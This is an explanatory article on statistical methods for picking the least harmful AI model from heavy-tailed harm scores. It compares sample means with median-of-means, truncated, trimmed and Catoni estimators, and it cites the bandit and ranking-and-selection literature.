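# Choosing the safest AI model from heavy-tailed harm scores: sample means, median-of-means and truncated estimators

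## Choosing among models from a sample of harm scores

Safety evaluators often have to pick one AI model from several candidates. They give each candidate a set of prompts, assign every output a harm score that is higher for more harmful outputs, and pick the candidate whose scores look lowest, usually by comparing averages. The scores may come from human raters, another model acting as judge, or records of the losses an output caused. Averages can be unreliable when a few rare outputs account for most of the harm, and statisticians have developed alternatives for such data. The main ones are median-of-means, which splits the sample into blocks and takes the median of their averages, and truncated means, which drop or reduce extreme values before averaging.

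Suppose an evaluator has five models and enough money to score 10,000 outputs. Each model answers 2,000 prompts drawn at random from a large pool that resembles actual use. Model i has an unobserved true mean harm μᵢ, the average score it would receive over the whole population of uses. The evaluator uses the sampled scores to try to pick the model with the smallest μᵢ, and picking any other model is a selection error.

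### Best-arm identification

Computer scientists study this problem as best-arm identification. The term "arm" comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Each arm pays out at random from its own unknown distribution, and a player tries to find the arm with the best mean. Only the final choice matters, not what the player earns along the way. Here an arm is a model and a sample is one scored output. Operations researchers call the same problem "ranking and selection" (Li, Fan and Hong, 2025, *UCB for Large-Scale Pure Exploration*) and report the probability of correct selection, which is one minus the probability of a selection error. Most of this literature is about finding the highest mean reward. Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2020), in *Statistically Robust, Risk-Averse Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, state the problem in losses instead, which suits harm scores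 better. Changing the sign of the values turns one version into the other.

Several groups have recently applied the framework to language models, mostly to save money. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, cite up to $2,829 for a single evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and roughly $40,000 for comparing nine models on nine benchmarks. Each figure covers one run, and models that behave somewhat randomly need repeated runs. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, use the same idea for human evaluation, where annotators' time is scarce.

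The difficulty of the choice depends mainly on the gap Δ, the difference in true mean between the best model and another. If the safest model has a true mean of 0.010 and the runner-up has 0.020, the gap is 0.010. With well-behaved scores, an evaluator needs roughly four times as many samples for the same reliability when the gap is halved.

*Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocols for the two standard versions of the problem. In the fixed-budget version, the evaluator knows in advance that there will be B samples. At each step the evaluator chooses a model and draws a score from it, and after the B-th sample the evaluator must name a winner. A good procedure makes the probability of error small for that B. Successive Rejects, a well-known procedure, drops the worst-looking model at the end of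 each phase. Its error probability is at most K² exp(−B/H), where K is the number of models and H measures the difficulty of the instance. Setting this bound equal to a tolerated error δ gives B = H ln(K²/δ). For five models, that is about 6.2H samples for δ = 5% and 6.9H for δ = 2.5%. Halving the tolerated error adds only about 0.7H samples because the bound falls exponentially as B grows. Much of the theory of heavy-tailed selection concerns whether the error still falls exponentially when the scores are heavy-tailed.

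In the fixed-confidence setting, the evaluator fixes δ and keeps sampling until a stopping rule is met. A procedure is δ-correct if the probability that it stops and returns the wrong arm is at most δ, and researchers judge it by how soon it stops. It must also certify its answer to within error probability δ, which a fixed-budget procedure need not do. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the fixed-budget problem is no harder than the fixed-confidence one, up to logarithmic factors, by converting any good fixed-confidence procedure into a fixed-budget one. The conversion splits the budget into stages and runs the procedure in each stage with a progressively looser error target. It abandons any run that uses up its share of the budget and returns the answer of the first run that stops by itself.

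Most model comparisons resemble the fixed-budget setting, since the benchmark's size and cost are known beforehand. A regulator who demands 99% confidence before a release is closer to the fixed-confidence setting.

An evaluator in either setting makes two decisions: how to divide the samples among the models, and what number to compute from each model's scores. Recent work on language models has mostly improved the first decision. According to Zouhar and colleagues, the simplest and most common baseline is to score every model on the same number of items, which wastes effort on models that clearly won't be chosen. Tolochinsky and colleagues needed up to 46% fewer model calls than a standard bandit algorithm to reach 95% accuracy, partly by predicting scores they had not yet collected. But Zouhar and colleagues assume scores between 0 and 1, and Tolochinsky and colleagues assume scores of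 exactly 0 or 1, so no single output can dominate the average by its size. Median-of-means and truncated means are options for the second decision, and the reason to use them is that a single extreme score can dominate the average when scores aren't limited in this way.

### The mean as estimate and as target

Mean-based evaluation estimates each model's μᵢ by the sample mean, the plain average of its scores, and ranks the models by those averages. According to *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluators often compute accuracy this way, as the grand mean of the question scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, formalizes the method by treating the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. The sample mean then estimates the population mean. Its typical error, called the standard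 error, is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n for n questions. If the scores are all 0 or 1, with average s̄, the standard error is √(s̄(1−s̄)/n).

Suppose that one model gives an unsafe answer to 1% of prompts and another to 2%, and that the evaluator scores 2,000 outputs from each. The standard error of the difference is about 0.0038, so the gap of 0.010 is 2.6 standard errors, and the evaluator picks the worse model about once in 200 comparisons. If the second model's rate is 1.5% instead, the evaluator picks the worse model about once in 13. Selection errors can therefore occur even when the scores are not heavy-tailed. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, includes a reanalysis of a public leaderboard in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. Giving both models the same prompts helps,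 because some prompts are hard for all models. If two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them prompt by prompt halves the variance of the difference.

Miller's formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution. In its usual form, the theorem requires the scores to have finite variance. Scores on right-or-wrong questions always do, but losses in dollars may not.

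Whether to compare models by mean harm is a separate question from whether the sample mean estimates it well. If N people use a model and the harms add up, the expected total is N times the mean, so the model with the lowest mean has the lowest expected total harm. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) similarly defines the best language model as the one with the lowest cumulative loss over a stream of prompts. Measures that ignore the size of harms can reverse the ranking. Suppose one model causes $1 of damage once in a hundred uses, and another causes $100,000 of damage once in a million uses. The second causes harm 10,000 times less often, but its mean is ten cents per use, compared with one cent for the first. Over ten million uses, the expected damage is $1 million for the second and $100,000 for the first. The median harm is zero for both, so it does not distinguish them.

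The argument weakens when harms are not additive, for instance when a single loss is large enough to bankrupt the operator. It also assumes that the prompts represent the model's uses. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a particular benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, and two models may differ significantly on the first without differing on the second. A benchmark has finitely many scores, so their mean and variance are always finite. Heavy tails become a problem when the evaluator uses those scores to draw conclusions about the wider set of uses.

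Evaluators who care more about bad outcomes than about totals can estimate other quantities, such as a quantile. The quantile at level q is the smallest value with at least a share q of the scores at or below it. At most one use in twenty causes a loss above the 95% quantile, which is known in finance as the value at risk.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 95% level is the mean of the worst 5% of outcomes. Unlike the 95% quantile, it depends on how large those outcomes are, and it exists whenever the mean does.

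Kagrecha and colleagues rank arms by a weighted sum of mean and CVaR, which lets the evaluator choose how much weight to put on the tail. If fewer than 5% of each model's uses cause any harm, the worst 5% contain all of it, and the 95% CVaR is exactly 20 times the mean. The two measures then rank the models identically, so the choice of weight does not affect the ranking.

### Moments, heavy tails and the Pareto distribution

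The variance is the average squared distance of a score from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. The moment of order r is the average of |X|ʳ, where X is the score. A higher order gives large scores more weight. The second moment is finite exactly when the variance is. Work on heavy tails often assumes only that the moment of order 1+ε is finite for some ε between 0 and 1, which can hold even when the variance is infinite. Kagrecha and colleagues assume only that some moment of order above 1 is finite, a condition barely stronger than having a mean. Agrawal, Juneja and Glynn (2019), in *Optimal δ-Correct Best-Arm Selection for General Distributions*, make the stronger assumption that the evaluator knows an upper bound on such a moment.

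A score has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly, as x grows, than any exponential curve. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto introduced to describe wealth. With smallest value m and tail index a, it has

P(X > x) = (m/x)ᵃ for x ≥ m.

Doubling x divides the probability by 2ᵃ, however large x already is. The moment of order r equals a·mʳ/(a−r) when r is below a, and is infinite otherwise. So the mean is finite only for a above 1, and the variance only for a above 2. A Pareto score with a = 1.5 and m = 1 has a mean of 3, a moment of order 1.25 equal to 6, and no finite variance. Small changes in the index move a great deal of harm into the tail:

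| Tail index a (with m = 1) | Mean | Variance | Chance that a score exceeds 1,000 | Share of total harm from the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 in a billion | 5% |
| 1.5 | 3 | infinite | 1 in 32,000 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 11 | infinite | 1 in 2,000 | 66% |

An evaluator cannot rule out a heavy tail by computing a standard deviation and finding it modest. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) points out that every sample is finite, so its variance is finite even when the variance of the underlying distribution is infinite. The same is true of the mean. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that when the true mean is infinite, repeated experiments usually give ordinary-looking averages but occasionally give an enormous one, and none of these averages is a reliable guide to the next.

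### Sparse, heavy-tailed and unbounded scores

People describe harm data as "heavy-tailed" when they mean any of several things. Scores are sparse when nearly all of them are zero. They are heavy-tailed when large values thin out more slowly than exponentially. They are unbounded when no fixed maximum exists. These properties come apart, as some invented scores illustrate:

| Score | Sparse | Heavy-tailed | Unbounded | Variance |
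|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for an unsafe output, else 0; one in 10,000 is unsafe | yes | no | no | 0.0001 |
| Severity from 1 to 10, spread over the scale | no | no | no | at most 20.25 |
| Minutes of lost work, exponential | no | no | yes | finite |
| Repair cost, lognormal (its logarithm is normal) | no | yes | yes | finite |
| Dollar loss, Pareto with a = 1.5 | no | yes | yes | infinite |
| No loss in 999 uses of 1,000, otherwise the Pareto loss above | yes | yes | yes | infinite |

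A score on a bounded scale cannot have infinite variance. Suppose a score X lies between 0 and R and has mean μ. Then X² is at most R·X, so the mean of X² is at most Rμ and the variance is at most Rμ − μ² = μ(R−μ). This bound is largest at μ = R/2, where it equals R²/4. Shifting the scale doesn't change the variance, so the same limit holds for any scale of width R. For example, the variance of a safety score from 0 to 1 is at most 0.25.

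Sparse scores on such a scale are still hard to work with, but for a different reason. Most samples of ordinary size contain no unsafe output. In the table's first row, the standard deviation is about 0.01, a hundred times the mean of 0.0001. Methods designed to limit the effect of a few huge values don't help here, because there are no huge values.

Harm scores in dollars or casualties have no natural scale and can be sparse, heavy-tailed and effectively unbounded at once. Both units still have limits, since a war cannot kill more people than are alive. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) notes that a fitted power law can imply an infinite mean for a physical quantity whose mean must be finite. The same problem arises in Newman's data on 119 wars. The fitted tail index is about 0.8, which implies an infinite mean, but the unit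 is battle deaths per 10,000 inhabitants, which cannot exceed 10,000.

At the sample sizes evaluators can collect, though, a very high cap on losses has much the same effect as no cap. For example, if Pareto losses with a = 1.5 and a minimum of $1 are capped at $100 million, the mean is almost exactly $3 and the variance is finite, but the standard deviation is about $200. Raising the cap to $10 billion leaves the mean at almost exactly $3 but increases the variance tenfold.

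Median-of-means and truncated means limit the influence of extreme scores. In heavy-tailed data, those scores cause most of the error in the sample mean, but they also account for much of the harm that the evaluator is trying to measure. Limiting their influence may make the estimates more stable but hide the difference between a safe model and a dangerous one. Choosing a model requires only the right order, not accurate estimates, so an estimator with a smaller average error may not lead to better choices. These estimators improve the choice only if they pick the model with the lowest true mean harm more often than the sample mean does from the same number of scored outputs, and whether they do may depend on the kind of score.

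## Why sample means choose wrongly when harm is heavy-tailed

An evaluator who picks the model with the lowest average harm score will eventually choose correctly as the sample grows, because each average converges to the true mean. This holds even for heavy-tailed scores, provided they have a mean. But the probability of choosing the wrong model falls more slowly when the tails are heavy, and the difference is large at the sample sizes evaluators can realistically collect.

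### Light tails and exponential decay

Glynn and Juneja (2004), in *A Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization*, studied the evaluator's rule of sampling from several populations and choosing the one with the smallest sample mean. For light-tailed scores, the probability of a wrong choice falls exponentially in the number of samples, and they worked out the rate. A score X is light-tailed if the average of exp(θX) is finite for all θ close enough to zero. Normal, exponential and all bounded scores qualify. Glynn and Juneja (2018), in *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, point out that the order of the means is therefore much easier to learn than their values, since the error in each estimated mean shrinks only like 1/√n.

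The calculation starts from a rate function I(x) for each model. The chance that an average of n scores ends up near x is roughly exp(−n·I(x)), where I(x) is zero at the true mean and grows on either side of it. For the evaluator to choose wrongly, the safest model's average must come out too high or a rival's too low, so that the two meet somewhere between the true means. The likeliest meeting point sets the rate. If the evaluator spends a share p₁ of n samples on the safest model and pⱼ on rival j, then

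P(error) ≈ exp(−nG), where G is the smallest value of p₁I₁(x) + pⱼIⱼ(x) over all x.

For normal scores, G = Δ²/(2(σ₁²/p₁ + σⱼ²/pⱼ)). With several rivals, the one with the smallest G determines how fast the overall error falls.

For scores of 0 or 1, Glynn and Juneja turn this into a stopping rule. With five models, if the safest has a mean harm score at least 0.1 below every other model's, about 2,180 samples in total keep the probability of choosing the wrong model below 5%, and about 3,330 keep it below 0.5%. Each further tenfold reduction in that probability requires about 1,150 more samples.

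The error falls this fast because a single light-tailed score can barely move a large average. The average is far from the true mean only if many scores deviate in the same direction, and the probability of this shrinks by a constant factor with each added sample.

### One large score is enough

When harm scores are heavy-tailed, the sample mean can choose the wrong model without any coincidence. Suppose model B's harm follows a Pareto distribution with tail index a = 1.5 and a minimum of 1/3, so its true mean is 1. Model A always scores exactly 1.2. B is the safer model, but the evaluator wrongly chooses A whenever B's sample mean exceeds 1.2.

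For that to happen, B's n scores must add up to more than 1.2n. They normally add up to about n, so a single score above 0.2n can supply the whole excess. The chance that a given score is that large is

P(X > 0.2n) = ((1/3)/(0.2n))^1.5 ≈ 2.15/n^1.5.

Any one of the n scores can be large enough to cause the error, so the probability of error is about n times the probability that a single score is that large, or 2.15/√n. That is 6.8% at n = 1,000 and 0.68% at n = 100,000. The approximation improves as n grows, and a finer calculation gives a figure closer to 6% at n = 1,000. At that sample size, a score must be at least 200 times B's mean to cause the error, and each score has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of being that large.

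If B's harm were exponential with the same mean of 1, the rate function would be I(x) = x − 1 − ln x, and the probability of error at n = 1,000 would be at most exp(−17.7), or about 2 in 100 million. With the Pareto scores, the evaluator needs about 46,000 samples to reduce that probability to 1% and 4.6 million to reduce it to 0.1%.

The same argument works for other tail indices. For a Pareto score with minimum m and a gap of Δ, the probability of choosing the wrong model is roughly (m/Δ)ᵃ/nᵃ⁻¹ once n is large. Reducing it tenfold takes about 3 times as many samples when a = 3, 10 times as many when a = 2, and 100 times as many when a = 1.5. A power-law tail therefore isn't always a practical problem. At n = 1,000, the sample mean picks model A over a Pareto model with a = 3 and a mean of 1 only about once in 27,000 comparisons.

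Research on selection problems in operations research established this polynomial decay more generally. Broadie, Han and Zeevi showed in *Implications of heavy tails on simulation-based ordinal optimization* (2007) that under heavy tails the probability of selecting the wrong system falls only polynomially. Blanchet, Liu and Zwart sharpened the estimates of this probability for choosing the system with the smallest mean in *Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization of Heavy-tailed Systems* (2008). They also noted that the decay rate depends on less detail about the distributions than in the light-tailed case. This is consistent with the mechanism, because the shape of the ordinary scores hardly matters if one huge score causes the error.

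Kagrecha and colleagues show that dividing the samples more cleverly does not solve the problem for any algorithm of the Successive Rejects type that ranks models by sample averages. This family includes equal allocation and sequential halving, which drops half of the remaining models after each round. For the same kind of pair as above, a Pareto model that is truly the better one and a rival with a constant score, the probability of error is at least about C/Tᵃ⁻¹, where T is the total budget and C is a positive constant that depends on the models and the algorithm. A good allocation can lower C but does not change the exponent. Ranking the models by CVaR does not help either, because the usual estimate of CVaR from a sample has the same power-law errors.

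### Samples that miss the extremes

In the example so far, a large score makes a safe model look dangerous. A dangerous model can also look safe, because rare, very large harms make up a good part of B's mean, and a sample without its usual share of them gives an average that is too low. Averages of Pareto scores with a = 1.5 approach a skewed distribution called a stable law, under which the sample mean falls below the true mean about two times in three. A heavy-tailed model therefore usually looks safer than it is, and occasionally looks much more dangerous. More data shrinks the typical shortfall but doesn't change how often the sample mean is too low.

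If B's rival always scores 0.9 instead of 1.2, B is the more harmful model. With 1,000 samples, B's average falls below 0.9 about one time in four, and the evaluator then wrongly picks B. If the rival always scores 1.1, B is safer by the same margin, and the evaluator wrongly rejects it about one time in eight. At this gap and sample size, the evaluator therefore wrongly picks B more often than it wrongly rejects B.

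With 10,000 samples the order is reversed, and the evaluator wrongly rejects B between 5% and 6% of the time but wrongly picks it less than 1% of the time. Harm scores cannot go below zero, so no single score can pull an average far down. An average that is much too low requires many low scores at once, and the probability of that falls exponentially as the sample grows. The probability that one large score makes an average much too high falls slowly, so this error dominates in large samples. It is the less dangerous error, because the evaluator passes over a safe model, possibly for one that is only slightly worse. In small samples the more dangerous error, wrongly picking B, is more common. This problem is most extreme when nearly all scores are zero, a case that a later section treats exactly.

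### What finite variance guarantees

Model B has infinite variance. If the variance is finite, Chebyshev's inequality gives a guarantee that holds whatever the distribution: with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample mean lies within

σ/√(nδ)

of the true mean, where σ is the standard deviation. The margin shrinks with n at the usual rate of 1/√n, but it grows quickly as the evaluator asks for more confidence. For normal scores, the margin grows only like √ln(1/δ).

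| Tolerated error δ | Margin for normal scores | Chebyshev's margin | Extra samples needed under Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.96 σ/√n | 4.5 σ/√n | 5 times as many |
| 1% | 2.58 σ/√n | 10 σ/√n | 15 times as many |
| 0.1% | 3.29 σ/√n | 32 σ/√n | 92 times as many |

Although Chebyshev's inequality is often loose, a better proof can't close this gap for the sample mean. Olivier Catoni constructed a simple distribution that almost attains the bound. From this, Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, conclude that Chebyshev's bound is essentially the best one for the sample mean when we know only that the variance is finite. Other estimators, including median-of-means, achieve the √ln(1/δ) rate under the same assumption.

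An example in *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) shows why no proof can improve much on Chebyshev's inequality without assuming more about the scores than their variance. Take n = 1,000 and a score that equals 1,000 with probability one in a million and is otherwise zero. Its mean is 0.001 and its variance is about 1. The sample has about a 0.1% chance of including the large score at least once, and if it does, the sample mean is at least 1. Chebyshev's inequality puts the chance of an error above 0.5 at no more than 0.4%, which is only about four times the true chance. For normal scores with the same variance, an error that large would be nearly 16 standard errors and would practically never happen.

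Bubeck and colleagues also cover infinite variance. If the central moment of order 1+ε (the average of |X−μ|^(1+ε)) is at most v, the sample mean exceeds the true mean by more than η with probability at most 3v/(n^ε·η^(1+ε)). The same kind of example shows that this bound is also tight up to a constant factor.

These are worst cases, however, and the worst distribution changes with n. In the example, the size and rarity of the bad score depend on the evaluator's sample size. For a fixed distribution with finite variance, the central limit theorem eventually describes ordinary-sized errors well. *Three Asymptotic Regimes for Ranking and Selection with General Sample Distributions* (Dong and Zhu, 2017) analyzes the choice between two systems. If the tolerated error stays fixed while the gap shrinks, the evaluator needs about z²(σ₁²+σ₂²)/Δ² samples from each system, where z is the normal quantile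 for the tolerated error. Finite variance is enough for this formula to hold in the limit. With standard deviations of 1, a gap of 0.1 and a tolerated error of 5%, that is about 540 samples each. The paper's exponential result for a fixed gap and a tolerated error going to zero assumes light tails.

The sample mean is therefore fairly reliable when the variance is finite and moderate, the gap is small and an error rate of 5% is acceptable, but much less reliable when an evaluator wants an error rate of one in a thousand and cannot rule out rare, very large harms.

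### Very many candidates

Extreme scores are more likely to cause a wrong choice when many models are compared. Li and colleagues note that procedures designed for normal scores sometimes do well on heavy-tailed data when there are fewer than about 20 candidates. But they cite two earlier reports, by Nelson and colleagues (2001) and by Shin, Broadie and Zeevi (*Tractable Sampling Strategies for Ordinal Optimization*), in which such procedures got substantially worse as the number of candidates approached 500. They think the likely cause is that errors from extreme values, which are negligible in a small comparison, accumulate across candidates. The central limit theorem may not help either when the budget per candidate is limited, because no candidate's sample grows large.

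Li and colleagues prove a result in favour of the sample mean for upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms. These algorithms give each candidate an index equal to its sample mean plus a bonus for having few samples, and always sample the candidate with the highest index. High scores are good in their setting. For harm, one would subtract the bonus and sample the candidate with the lowest index. An algorithm is sample-optimal if a budget proportional to the number of candidates k keeps the probability of correct selection above some positive constant as k grows without limit. No algorithm can achieve this with a budget that grows more slowly than k.

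The theorem has three main conditions. Each candidate's bonus must depend only on its own sample size and shrink to zero as that size grows. All candidates' variances must fall below a single finite bound, though their distributions may otherwise differ and may be heavy-tailed. The best candidate must beat every other by at least a fixed gap γ. The algorithm does not require the values of the variance bound or the gap. At the end, it selects the candidate it has sampled most often, which is not always the one with the best average.

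The proof uses the lowest value that the best candidate's index ever reaches. Once an inferior candidate's index drops below that value, the algorithm never samples that candidate again. With bounded variances, reaching this point takes a limited number of samples per candidate on average, so the total number of samples grows only in proportion to k. A second result allows the gaps to shrink as k grows, provided that the i-th candidate trails the best by (i/k)^β with β below 1/2. For this result, the bonus must be large enough relative to the variance bound, so the evaluator must know such a bound.

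The experiments used between 32 and 32,768 candidates, with 500 repetitions for each setting. Scores came from lognormal, Student's t and Pareto distributions with variances of about 1. The t distribution had three degrees of freedom and the Pareto a tail index of 3, so both had infinite third moments. The best candidate's mean led by at least 0.1, and the budget was 100 samples per candidate when all the others were tied and 30 when their means were spread out. Two algorithms that meet the conditions, UCBE and MOSS, still performed well as the number of candidates grew. In the tied setting with lognormal scores, UCBE stayed above 50% correct. A greedy algorithm with no bonus was much less accurate, but its accuracy stayed above zero. The accuracy of the well-known UCB1 algorithm fell towards zero, apparently because its bonus grows with the total number of samples taken, so it keeps returning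 to clearly inferior candidates. That is a fault in how it allocates samples, not in the sample mean.

This is good evidence that heavy tails alone do not make selection by sample mean fail, but it is weaker evidence for an evaluator with five models and a low tolerance for error. Sample-optimality requires only that the probability of success stay above zero. For a variance of 1 and a gap of 0.1, as in the experiments, the theorem's lower bound on that probability is below 10⁻⁷¹. The algorithms did far better than that, but even a 50% success rate, which is impressive among 32,768 candidates, would be poor among five.

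The direction of the tail also matters. Extreme lognormal and Pareto scores were good outcomes in the experiments, whereas extreme harm scores are bad ones. UCBE and MOSS generally did worse with Student's t scores, which can be extreme in either direction. Li and colleagues suggest that a few very low early scores can make the best candidate look poor, so the algorithm seldom returns to it. One huge early harm score would have the same effect on the safest model. The theorem still applies to harm scores because it depends only on the variances, but the more favourable experimental results may not hold.

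The guarantee's main limitation is its variance condition. Any cap on harm satisfies the condition, but a very high cap, like the one on the Pareto losses in the previous section, can leave the variance so large that the guarantee is of little use. Li and colleagues leave open whether their results hold when the variance is infinite, as in model B. They conjecture that sample-optimality extends to some algorithms that replace the sample mean with a truncated or weighted one.

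## How median-of-means and truncated means work

Median-of-means and truncated means limit how far one very large score can move an estimate. Statisticians have proved that the error of both estimators stays small with high probability, even when the scores are heavy-tailed.

### Median-of-means

To compute a median-of-means, the evaluator chooses a number k, splits the n scores at random into k blocks of N = n/k scores, averages each block, and takes the median of the k averages. Suppose the blocks are (0, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (0, 300, 0). Their averages are 1/3, 1 and 100, so the estimate is 1, while the plain average of all nine scores is about 34. Which estimate is better depends on how often scores of 300 occur in actual use, and nine scores are too few to tell.

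Nemirovsky and Yudin proposed a form of this estimator in 1983, Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani another in 1986, and Alon, Matias and Szegedy a third in 1999. Lugosi and Mendelson give a short proof of its guarantee, which requires only that the scores are independent and have a finite standard deviation σ:

1. The average of one block has standard deviation σ/√N. By Chebyshev's inequality, it misses the true mean by more than 2σ/√N with probability at most 1/4.
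2. If the median misses by more than 2σ/√N, at least half of the block averages must miss by that much too.
3. The blocks are independent, so on average at most k/4 of them miss. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a count of independent events can exceed its average, puts the probability of k/2 or more misses at no more than exp(−k/8).
4. Setting k = 8 ln(1/δ) makes this probability δ. Each block then has N = n/(8 ln(1/δ)) scores, and the margin 2σ/√N becomes σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n).

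The estimator therefore turns a weak guarantee for each block's mean into a strong one for the median of those means. With n = 2,000 and δ = 1%, the rule gives 37 blocks of 54 scores. One enormous score can distort only one block's mean, and at least 18 other block means must also be far from the true mean for the median to be far from it.

Step 3 is quite loose. If each of 37 blocks misses with probability 1/4, the exact probability that 19 or more miss is about 0.05%, a twentieth of the 1% that the proof allows. By exact calculation, 19 blocks are enough for δ = 1%. The blocks can then be larger, which reduces the guaranteed margin from 12.1σ/√n to 8.7σ/√n.

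### Truncated means

A truncated mean uses a threshold B, and in the version that Bubeck and colleagues analyze, scores above B count as zero. A lower B makes the estimate more stable but leaves out more of the harm, so the choice of B has to balance the two.

Suppose the scores are never negative and the evaluator knows a number u that is at least the mean of the squared score. The bias is the harm that truncation removes, namely the average contribution of scores above B. Any such score X is at most X²/B, so the bias is at most u/B. The remaining scores lie between 0 and B, which lets the evaluator apply Bernstein's inequality, a bound for averages of limited scores that takes their variance into account. With probability at least 1 − δ, their average falls short of its own expected value by no more than

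√(2u ln(1/δ)/n) + B ln(1/δ)/(3n).

Raising B shrinks the bias but increases the last term. Setting B = √(un/ln(1/δ)) makes the bias at most √(u ln(1/δ)/n) and the last term a third of that bound. The total shortfall is then at most about 2.75√(u ln(1/δ)/n), which depends on δ in the same way as the median-of-means bound.

Bubeck and colleagues use a more general rule, which also covers infinite variance. If u bounds the moment of order 1+ε, the threshold for the t-th score is

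Bₜ = (ut/ln(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε)).

The threshold rises as scores arrive, so a large score that would count as zero early in the sample may count in full later. An algorithm that draws scores one at a time can update this average without storing the earlier scores. The drawback is a larger constant, 4 instead of 2.75 when ε = 1.

For the earlier Pareto score with a = 1.5, a mean of 3 and a moment of order 1.25 equal to 6, the rule's final threshold is about 310 with 1,000 scores and δ = 1%. If the evaluator applies that threshold to the whole sample, about five samples in six contain no score above it. The expected value of the estimate is nevertheless 2.83, below the true mean, because the rare scores above 310 account for 6% of the mean. An evaluator who wrongly assumed a finite variance, with a mean squared score of at most 20, would set the threshold near 66. The expected estimate would then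 be 12% below the true mean, and the guarantee would not hold.

For harm scores, the bias is always downward, so truncation makes models look safer than they are, especially those with the heaviest tails. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) also points out that the truncated mean is not entirely data-driven, because the user must supply the order of the moment and a bound on it. Bubeck and colleagues mention a third weakness, which is that the threshold applies to a score's distance from zero. Adding the same constant to every score can therefore change which model looks safest. This matters little for dollar losses, where zero means no harm, but more for a rating scale with an arbitrary starting point.

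A truncated mean is easy to compute, and its guarantee extends to some dependent data. *On tail-robust autocovariance matrix estimation for high-dimensional and potentially nonstationary time series* (2026) proves such a guarantee for observations whose dependence fades with time. The truncation threshold is lower than for independent data by a factor of log n, and the error bound is optimal up to a factor of log n.

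### Trimmed means

A trimmed mean drops the k largest and k smallest scores and averages the rest, so the evaluator doesn't need to set a threshold or know a bound on a moment. Classical versions drop a fixed share of the sample, such as 10% at each end. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) shows that dropping about ln(4/δ) scores at each end is enough to give an error proportional to σ√(ln(1/δ)/n) for any distribution with finite variance. For δ = 1%, that is six scores at each end, whether the sample has a thousand scores or a million.

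They also prove guarantees for infinite variance and for samples with some corrupt scores, which a malfunctioning automated judge might produce. If up to a fraction η of the scores may be corrupt, the evaluator drops a further ηn scores from each end.

In a sample of 1,000 from the Pareto distribution above, trimming the six largest scores removes almost 18% of the expected total, so the trimmed mean averages about 2.5 instead of 3. *Visible Tails* (Do and Nguyen, 2026) splits the error of a trimmed mean into this bias and the random fluctuation of the remaining scores. Both vanish as the sample grows for any distribution with a mean, provided the trimmed share shrinks to zero. The paper also gives a condition, for rewards, under which the spread of the retained values indicates how much the trimmed values contribute to the mean. Under this condition, the contribution from an event of probability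 p is at most a fixed multiple of the standard error that the other values would have in a sample of size 1/p. Pareto rewards satisfy a version of the condition if their tail index is bounded away from 1. A reward that is zero except for a rare large payout does not, because the retained values are all zero and have no spread.

### Catoni's estimator

Olivier Catoni's estimator reduces the influence of large scores gradually, without a cutoff. The sample mean is the value y at which the differences Xᵢ − y add up to zero. Catoni replaced each difference with ψ(α(Xᵢ − y)), where α is a scale that the evaluator sets and, for positive x,

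ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2).

For negative x, the function is the mirror image. It is close to x for small differences and grows only logarithmically for large ones, so a difference of 1,000 on this scale counts as about 13. The proof also relies on the logarithm. It gets exponentially small error probabilities from bounds that involve the average of exp(ψ), and exponentiating ψ leaves a quadratic expression whose average depends only on the mean and variance.

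With α tuned to σ and δ, the error is below σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 2 ln(1/δ))) with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The constant √2 in this bound is the best possible.

Catoni's estimator is also biased when the scores are skewed. *Berry–Esseen Bounds and Moderate Deviations for Catoni-Type Robust Estimation* (Cai, Li and Xu, 2026) shows that the estimates centre on a value that generally differs from the true mean. The paper bounds the difference at about ασ². At the usual setting of α, this bound is of the same order as the random error, so it does not rule out a noticeable bias. If α shrinks faster than 1/√n, the bias becomes negligible, but large scores then have more influence on the estimate.

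The estimator's main practical drawback is that the evaluator must know σ or an upper bound on it. Cai and colleagues also study a version that uses the sample's own standard deviation, and *Tuning free Catoni type joint robust estimation* (2025) introduces one that estimates the mean and variance together. Both versions need more than a finite variance for some of their guarantees.

### Comparing the guarantees

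The table gives each estimator's proven error margin in multiples of σ/√n, except for the truncated mean. Its margin is in multiples of √(u/n), which is always at least as large as σ/√n.

| Estimator | What the evaluator must supply | Margin at δ = 1% | Margin at δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean (Chebyshev) | nothing | 10 | 31.6 |
| Median-of-means | δ, which sets the number of blocks | 12.1 | 14.9 |
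| Truncated mean, one threshold | δ and the moment bound u | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| Trimmed mean | δ | 32.9 | 38.2 |
| Catoni, large n | δ and a bound on σ | 3.3 | 3.9 |

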